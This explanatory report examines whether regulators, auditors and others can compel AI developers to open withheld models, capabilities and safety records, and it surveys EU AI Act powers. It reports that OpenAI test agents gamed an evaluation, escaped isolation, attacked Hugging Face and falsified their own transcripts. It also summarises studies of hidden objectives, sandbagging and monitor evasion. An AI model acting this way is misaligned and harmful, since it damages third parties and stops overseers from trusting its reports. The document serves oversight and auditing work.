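# Can outsiders compel AI developers to open withheld models, capabilities and safety records?

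## What does it mean to have a right of access to what an AI developer withholds?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each decides for itself how much outsiders may see or use. Such a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to go through the developer, usually by sending requests over the internet. The developer sets the terms of use, tests the model before release, and keeps most of the test results to itself.

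An outsider who wants something an AI developer withholds can ask for it or try to force the company to provide it. An access right here means a legal claim to see or use something, enforceable by a court or authority if the company refuses. The difference between asking and compelling became a practical matter in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the fullest record of how the agents did it was on OpenAI's own servers.

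### What developers hold back, and who wants it

Developers withhold four kinds of things. The first is a model's weights, which are the most sensitive because a thief can copy them and the developer can't get the copy back. The second is the use of particular capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, which a developer may keep from the public entirely or offer only to vetted users under what companies call a trusted-access programme. The third is a model's internals, meaning the activity inside it as it works. There are several levels of access between black-box access (seeing only the answers) and white-box access (seeing the weights and internal activity too). The fourth is safety records, meaning test results, incident logs, risk assessments and the internal decisions that followed from them.

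Few outsiders want all four kinds of access. A regulator mostly needs records, to check whether a company has obeyed the law. An auditor may need both records and internals, and a researcher may want to repeat a test that the company has published. Someone suing over an injury wants the documents that prove the case. A shareholder wants to know whether the directors are ignoring a danger to the business, and has no use for the weights. Someone who wants to use a restricted model, such as a bank's security team looking for holes in its own software, may not care about the incident log. A legal argument that works for one of these outsiders can therefore be useless to another.

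Developers have real reasons to refuse access. A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers as readily as defenders, and Anthropic held back its Mythos model in spring 2026 because of cybersecurity risk. Access also makes theft easier. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that even someone who can only send requests may be able to extract training data, get round the safeguards, or "distil" the model by training a cheaper imitation on its answers. Companies add that their methods are trade secrets (commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential), that logs contain personal data, and that giving outsiders access takes staff time and computing power. The risk of theft is a strong reason to withhold a model's weights but a weak reason to withhold a risk assessment, whereas a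 company can stretch trade secrecy to cover nearly anything it has written down.

The main argument for access is that outsiders otherwise have only the company's word. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by a public agency, and objects that public safety in AI depends on the discretion of a few executives. Another argument is that restricting defensive tools leaves some people unprotected. If a developer gives a model that finds software flaws only to a chosen group of companies, those companies can repair their systems early, while a hospital or volunteer software project outside the group stays exposed to attackers who may soon have a similar tool. But each extra defender is also one more place from which the tool could leak and be misused. Hardly anyone proposes giving such tools to everybody,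 so much of the disagreement is about who should decide who gets them.

### Permission, promise and right

Outsiders sometimes see a lot of withheld material. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes access that went far beyond what the public gets and included raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes on its way to an answer. But METR had no right to this access. Any of the four companies could have refused, and none has to grant it again.

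A promise of access is often only slightly firmer than permission. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) the same access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge but welcomed them anyway, since "no one was forcing OpenAI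 to do anything". He is right, and this is the weakness of a pledge. A public statement does not usually create a contract with anyone, so the difference between the pledge and the terms gave no evaluator an obvious legal claim.

A company's promises can become rights when it makes them to someone who can enforce them. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In return they secured 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, has tracked since. One concession put a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in charge of reviewing how the company develops and releases models. But OpenAI owes the concessions to the attorneys general and the nonprofit. The public cannot read the contract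 wording that sets the committee's powers, because OpenAI has not published it. Outsiders' knowledge of how the committee has used those powers, including two formal requests to delay a model, comes from its chairman's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

### Five questions for any claimed right

People use the phrase "right of access" loosely, about arrangements that differ enormously in force. Five questions sort them out.

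1. Who holds it? A regulator's power to demand a document does nothing for a journalist who wants to read the same document, unless some further rule makes the regulator publish it.
2. What does it cover? A right to see a summary of test results is not a right to run the tests again. Sometimes a right covers only the way a decision is made: in trust law, for instance, a beneficiary often cannot demand a payment from the trustee who controls the money, only proper consideration.
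3. What triggers it? Some rights exist all the time. Others lie dormant until an accident, a lawsuit or a sale, and the definition of the triggering event then does most of the work.
4. Which body enforces it? This may be a court, a regulator, or an arbitrator whom both sides chose in a contract.
5. What happens on refusal? A fine, a court order and the loss of permission to sell a product are all possible answers. If the only answer is bad publicity, the outsider has permission or a promise, whatever the parties call it.

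### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The outside inquiry into the July attack is a good case for these questions because the investigators published their terms along with their findings.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found one another through a shared software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, chiefly to learn how the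 automated scorer worked. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted that figure with the earlier understanding that one or two agents were involved, a clear example of why outside checking matters.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack, and on 29 July it reached an agreement with the investigators. Any access belonged to three people under that agreement: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their own estimate, to work through the data. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to advise on OpenAI's own inquiry.

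The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how far they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last of these. It also fixed the period, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. METR could therefore describe in great detail what the agents did in one week, but could not examine whether OpenAI should have stopped them. This gap matters because, as Not For Private Gain notes from details OpenAI itself released, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious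 activity to the evaluation by 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required".

Within those limits, the investigators saw about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw chains of thought and the contents of the main message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls an internal research prototype not intended for release. The investigators could not question this model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted it, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution after such an incident, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test how the model behaves under other conditions.

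No law triggered the inquiry, which happened because OpenAI invited it. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. By their account, an attack of this size on a real company, launched from inside a test, did not count.

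In the terms METR made public, no outside body had the power to enforce the agreement either. OpenAI had accepted from the start that the investigators could outline the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, it allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. Their protection was a statement at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The statement carries some weight, because METR would damage its own reputation by signing it falsely. But METR also admitted in a footnote that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. A government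 inspector with a statutory power to enter would have less reason for that worry.

OpenAI came closest to refusing access in early August. After the planned two days on site, the investigators doubted that their sample was complete. On 3 August they sent OpenAI an optional proposal for much broader data, adding that they could go ahead without it if they said so in print. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time, and invited them back for two more days. During that visit they took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could find the author of three. OpenAI ran its own larger check and concluded that the transcripts held only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then gathered some 1,200 transcripts by a simpler and more transparent search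 and asked the investigators in for a third visit. The final set captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

The investigators learned only on that third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which they found in about 7 per cent of the files. If OpenAI had stopped after the second visit, the published account would probably have missed this, and the investigators could only have recorded that their data was incomplete. METR praises OpenAI's openness and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. On the facts it describes, the praise looks fair, because cooperation produced more, and faster, than a hostile demand might have, but OpenAI decided whether to grant each extension.

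California's attorney general instead sued the company in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A party to a lawsuit can ask the judge to order the other side to hand over relevant documents, and a company that defies the order risks court penalties.

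## How much access does an outsider need to check a developer's claims?

The access an outsider needs depends on the claim. Checking whether a hiring model treats men and women alike takes far less access than checking that a model has no hidden aims. Until the outsider knows what to ask for, a court order or the developer's consent doesn't help much, and a request that is too broad gives the developer an easy reason to refuse.

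### What each level of access adds

A tester who sees only a model's answers can show that the model has a skill, such as writing a working cyberattack, by getting it to use that skill. Failure is harder to interpret because public versions usually have filters, and the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore see value in testing before release with the filters off, and in reading the model's chain of thought, which can help distinguish refusal from inability.

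The next kind of access is to the probabilities a language model gives every possible next word before choosing one. A tester who sees them can tell how close the model came to a different answer without asking the same question thousands of times. The tester can also use them to guide attacks, by rewording a prompt and watching whether the forbidden answer becomes more likely. An outsider can also work backwards from the probabilities to the model's size and design, which Charnock and colleagues point out is a risk to the developer.

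Internal activity means the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it works. Testers can train a small program, known as a probe, to recognise patterns in this activity, such as those that accompany lying, and so may catch a false reply that seems honest. With the model's weights, testers can also calculate how each change to a prompt would shift the answer, which lets them search for failures systematically. They can also train the model further, or "fine-tune" it. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't display, and it shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

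Training data reveals less than people tend to assume. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues observe in *Auditing AI*, written soon after Twitter published its recommendation code, that the same data can produce a discriminatory model or a fair one. The data still shows how carefully the company chose and cleaned it, and it can help explain a fault that other tests have found.

Access to documents and staff matters for checking claims about the company itself, because no test of a model can reveal whether managers read a warning and ignored it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to see governance records and interview employees as well as inspect the model.

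An outsider can have some kinds of access without others, and the usual labels obscure this. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box access" for a partial view of a model's internals, such as word probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the same phrase means having the logs, the prompts and the record of an agent's actions, but nothing from inside the model. A contract that promised "grey-box access" without defining it could mean either. The British defence think tank RUSI recommends a shared set of terms in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which could help prevent disputes over what a contract covers.

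### Can more testing make up for less access?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far one resource can replace another in an audit. Their auditor is a probe trained to answer one audit question. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see (access), how many queries it had to work with (data), and how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, it contained (compute). They trained a probe at every combination, scored it on examples it had not seen, and drew lines connecting the combinations that scored equally well. Where a line connects much access and few queries to little access and many queries, an auditor can substitute queries for access, or access for queries.

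| Audit question | Models audited | Queries | Probe size in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

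In each task, the first level of access was the answer alone. Later levels added the raw score or word probabilities, then the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer closest to the output.

On the first question, seeing inside the model hardly mattered. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups, so an auditor can calculate it from the model's answers and mainly needs to collect enough of them. More access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

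The second question gave nearly the opposite result. The simulated developer cheats by reporting the model's response to a similar input, chosen so that the verdict flips while the model's confidence stays about the same. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Probes given only the yes-or-no verdict scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, then the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, bringing the total to only about 0.7. Extra queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the verdict, and only up to roughly 100 per model.

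Lie detection fell in between. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer raised its score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at the largest data size. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra data could make up for the missing layers.

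Those lies were all of one type, in which the researchers told the model to deceive about true-or-false statements. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other types of lie, the average score with full access and maximum data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model switches its answer under pressure, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. More access sometimes lowered the scores, probably because the probes had learned features specific to the lies they were trained on.

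These numbers are useful for bargaining but shouldn't be written directly into a statute. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features. The probes needed labelled examples, and a real auditor rarely has thousands of a model's replies with the lies marked. "Compute" meant the size of a small probe, which has little to do with the cost of a real investigation. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound, since a better method might score higher with the same resources. But their contour charts plot the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data, which inflates the scores somewhat. The grid also covers access only as far as hidden layers, leaving out weights, training data, logs and documents.

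The broad pattern is still believable. A regulator investigating discrimination would lose little by accepting thousands of free queries instead of fighting for access to the model's internals. For a regulator who suspects the developer of doctoring responses, queries would not be an adequate substitute.

### Looking for what a model conceals

The argument about access used to be more absolute. In 2024, outside testers of the leading private models could mostly see only the models' answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this could not support serious scrutiny. They reasoned that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and that testers can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying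 fault. Cen and colleagues had compared black-box testing to crash-testing a car and judged it often "more than enough".

In 2025 a team led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic ran an experiment on this question (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Developers often train a model using a second one, the reward model, which scores its answers. Marks's team gave their model the hidden objective of exploiting the reward model's supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and concealing that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to the discovery, while the team limited to ordinary queries failed.

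This is good evidence that deeper access can be decisive, but it comes from four teams auditing one model. The teams that succeeded had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear how much each helped. The data was also unusually helpful because it included invented documents describing about fifty of the quirks, and an auditor who found them could read about the fault in plain English. A developer whose model learned a bad goal by accident would have no such documents to hand over.

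The December 2025 replication rebuilt the model on Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 but did not repeat the contest. The new model exploited even quirks that the researchers had held back from one stage of its training. Two black-box methods had exposed the original model. Prompting it to write the user's next message worked in 1.2 per cent of samples, and prompting it to continue a description of itself in the third person worked in 11.4 per cent. Both methods failed almost completely on the copy. The researchers did find a feature (a recurring pattern of activity) inside the new model that switched on when it was exploiting a quirk. It is unclear whether an auditor who didn't already know the secret would have understood that feature.

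Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that access to a model's internals is decisive. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and had an AI agent try to find them. With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as raw text. Tools that read internal activity did worse. On the hardest models to audit, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

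This result has two caveats. An ordinary chat account doesn't let users give a model raw text, so outsiders may need the developer's permission to use even the winning "black-box" tool. The agent also often failed to use evidence it already had, so a skilled person might get more out of the internal tools.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested human auditors on a harder problem, detecting "sandbagging", where a model hides its abilities during tests. A team at AISI, the UK government's testing body, and its partners prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed. The auditors judged one of the five correctly using prompting and a view of the models' internals, and two when they could also train the models. Training on a single correct example brought every sandbagging model back to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other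 models too, so the auditors couldn't treat a jump in scores as proof of concealment. That may not matter much to a regulator who mainly needs to know how dangerous a model could be, because fine-tuning reveals the ability whether or not the model was hiding it.

Auditors do better against models that aren't hiding anything. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage it but did not train them to conceal anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated auditor caught all three and cleared two harmless models.

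The main difficulty is that a model that behaves well only when it detects a test leaves the same record of answers as one that always behaves well. Apollo Research (2026) argues from this that outside evaluators need white-box access. Apollo is such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the answer, but the reasoning holds regardless. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that testing answers is enough to measure bias or show that a capability exists, but not to show that a hidden objective doesn't. This distinction seems right. They concede that current methods of reading a model's internals can't close the gap alone. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies with 1 per cent false alarms, but given the drop to 0.67 on unfamiliar lies in Goyal's study, nobody should certify a model based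 on one probe.

### Letting auditors in without letting the model out

To reduce the risk of leaks, the developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let auditors run their tools remotely but not copy the weights. These can include tools that work on the model's internals. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Charnock and colleagues add measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an auditor opens, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms on the company's premises.

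On-site review can still leave investigators dependent on the developer. In the Hugging Face inquiry, they spent six days at OpenAI's offices but relied on its staff to fetch the data.

Secure enclaves offer a more technical answer. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine can't read. *Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out how an audit might run inside one:

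1. The enclave starts from a known piece of software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of what is running, which anyone can check.
2. The developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its test, and both upload them. Neither has to show its material to the other.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the result to digital fingerprints of that model and that test.

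If the developer also serves customers from an enclave, a similar record can show users that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. That would address a basic worry about any outside audit, which is that the company submits one model and sells another.

So far the audit protocol runs only on smaller, compressed versions of models, so the developer must still convince others that the compressed version behaves like the full one. Enclaves for running large models are further along. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service and a published Anthropic design as signs that the approach is "becoming operationally feasible". But those systems protect customers' prompts and developers' weights, and running a model privately is easier than auditing one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that users must still trust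 whoever runs the data centre to guard the chips against physical tampering. If the developer owns the machines, auditors would have to trust the company they are auditing to protect them.

An enclave is also best at running tests written in advance. If it only runs an agreed test and reports the result, it does not allow the kind of follow-up visit that uncovered the falsified transcripts at OpenAI.

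Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

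## What can European and British authorities demand?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can legally demand that an AI developer hand over documents, give access to its models or withdraw them from sale. The EU's 2024 AI Act grants these powers, which took effect for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Britain has no equivalent. In spring 2026, Britain's AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos model while the Commission was still holding meetings about it. But AISI had no legal right to test the model, and Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of a later version.

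The *EU AI Act* sets two layers of duties for developers, whom it calls "providers". Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, tell the firms that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model under an open licence doesn't free its developer from these added duties. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce either set of duties, through its AI Office. National authorities can ask it to act.

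### Documents

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, specify the information required, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete reply. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand, but doesn't have to. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their mistakes.

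This power covers a broad range of safety records, including incident logs and risk assessments that managers ignored, as long as the Commission can connect them to one of the company's duties. Its weakness is that the company searches its own records. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's first set of transcripts was far from complete. The Commission could fine a company for an incomplete answer like that, but it would have to notice first, and nothing in Articles 91 to 93 allows officials to search the company's offices.

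### The model itself

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to determine whether it is obeying the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a warning from the office's scientific advisers. In the second case, the office does not have to ask for documents first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

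Article 92 mentions access through APIs (which let software send requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, so a company could have argued that they were off limits. The Commission closed most of that gap on 20 July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work. The Commission may now ask for access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. This access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". A developer could still argue in court that the regulation goes further than the article it implements, but the Commission would probably win because "further appropriate technical means" is a loose phrase.

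OpenAI promised embedded evaluators the same level of access and then narrowed the terms, but here the Commission sets the terms. It can specify how fast the connection must be, and the company must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to stop logging the evaluators' activity, so that the company doesn't learn what the tests are.

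The company has some protection. The request must give reasons, a deadline and a warning about fines, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The company can also ask for more time if it explains why.

The Commission may find it harder to choose evaluators than to get access to models. It can appoint outside experts, either directly from its scientific panel or after a public call. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Organisations that work by agreement with developers have much of the experience of testing unreleased models, so the Commission may have to accept less independence to get experienced evaluators. The company can object that an expert fails the criteria, but it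 cannot veto the appointment.

### Orders and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That condition does not apply to withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. The Commission must still find withdrawal "necessary and appropriate", and a court would presumably expect good evidence for it.

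A company can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. An authority can then enforce them, unlike the pledges on embedded evaluators.

In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and a breach looks likely at first sight. All of these orders require a company to hold something back or make it safer. Article 93 doesn't let the Commission make a developer release a model or share it with anyone else.

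The penalty for refusing is the same at every stage. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently withholds documents, denies access to a model or ignores an order. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can see the documents those findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file under strict terms. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to act. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to ten years in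 total, not counting time in court.

A fine may still be too weak to compel access. Article 101's instructions for setting amounts mention "periodic penalty payments", which grow until a company complies, but the article gives the Commission only the power to fine. A company that refused access would therefore face a capped sum, which the Commission could presumably impose again if the refusal continued. A developer that valued its secrecy at more than 3 per cent of turnover could pay. The threat of losing European customers is probably stronger, although a developer that defied an order to withdraw a model would also face only a fine under Article 101.

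### Who can prompt the Commission, and who sees the result

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, has the most direct route. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or meets the test for systemic risk and should carry the extra duties. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require at least a simple majority of members to support it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work. The Commission does not have to act on an alert or a request.

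Firms that build products on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission if they think the developer has broken its duties. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must give their names, explain why they qualify and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. If a complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings that could result in a fine, it must hear from the firm that complained before closing them.

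The complaint channel is of little use to someone who can't get access to a model. A bank refused entry to a developer's trusted-access programme probably doesn't qualify to complain, because it has built nothing on the restricted model. Even if it did qualify, the duties it could complain about cover documentation, copyright and safety, but not the choice of customers. Researchers and injured users have to rely on other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act for data held by the largest online platforms and the product liability rules for evidence in a lawsuit.

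Even a successful complainant may never see what the Commission finds, because *Article 78* requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. The "strictly necessary" limit also gives a company grounds to resist a sweeping request.

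In proceedings over a fine, the July regulation allows the Commission to disclose material that a company has marked as confidential if the label is wrong or an overriding interest justifies disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Still, the Act mostly gives access to the Commission, and the public benefits only indirectly.

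### Models kept in-house or out of Europe

The powers apply to providers, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as organisations that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. A developer might therefore try to escape these powers by limiting who gets a model, keeping it out of Europe, or using it only internally.

Limiting access is the weakest of these escapes. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include offering it through an API or copying it onto a customer's own machines, whether for payment or free. None depends on the number of customers. If Anthropic gave Mythos to a single vetted company in the EU in the course of business, it would probably have placed the model on the market, even though the public couldn't use it.

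The Commission has much less power over a model that nobody in the EU can use, because the developer has not put it on the EU market and an order to withdraw it would change nothing. This also gives developers leverage, since they can delay a European launch if they dislike the Commission's demands. That leverage is weaker for a company that already sells other models in the EU, because the Commission can still investigate those.

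Internal use is the hardest case. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that handles complaints from a company's French customers seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only helps researchers write code for its successor does.

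Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. He finds arguments for coverage in the Act's rules on scope, including one that reaches systems whose output people use in the EU. That rule would not be enough on its own here, because the powers in Articles 91 to 93 concern models, which the Act distinguishes from systems built on them. He also examines two exceptions as arguments against coverage, one for models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and the other for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

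In the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents ran on an unreleased research prototype during a test, so OpenAI could plausibly claim both exceptions. The Commission could reply that a commercial developer's research is rarely *solely* scientific, and that the exception for pre-market testing excludes testing in real-world conditions, although it is debatable whether an escape from a test counts as that. On the text alone, the company seems to have the better argument about a model that never contributes to a product, and the Commission has the better one once the model does.

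Companies may prefer not to argue over what authorities can demand. According to a headline on Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission also tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. Pistillo gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it.

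For general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act's rules apply only from 2 August 2027, according to an earlier European Commission FAQ.

### From talks to formal requests

The best-known European attempts to see a restricted model came before the Commission had any of these powers. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a cybersecurity model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer. He said the Commission had also held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, but had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. He avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access.

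Anthropic would have faced no penalty under the Act for refusing at that point. Critics who took the episode as proof that the law lacked enforcement power were judging it three months too early. A better question at the same briefing was how the Commission would stop a model like this from leaking if several EU bodies had access to it. Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

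When the Commission gained its new powers, it described technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, its staff and a company discuss the company's practices. The Commission said that it might use the new powers where those talks were not enough.

The AI Office still moved quickly. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published that December). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by the 26th.

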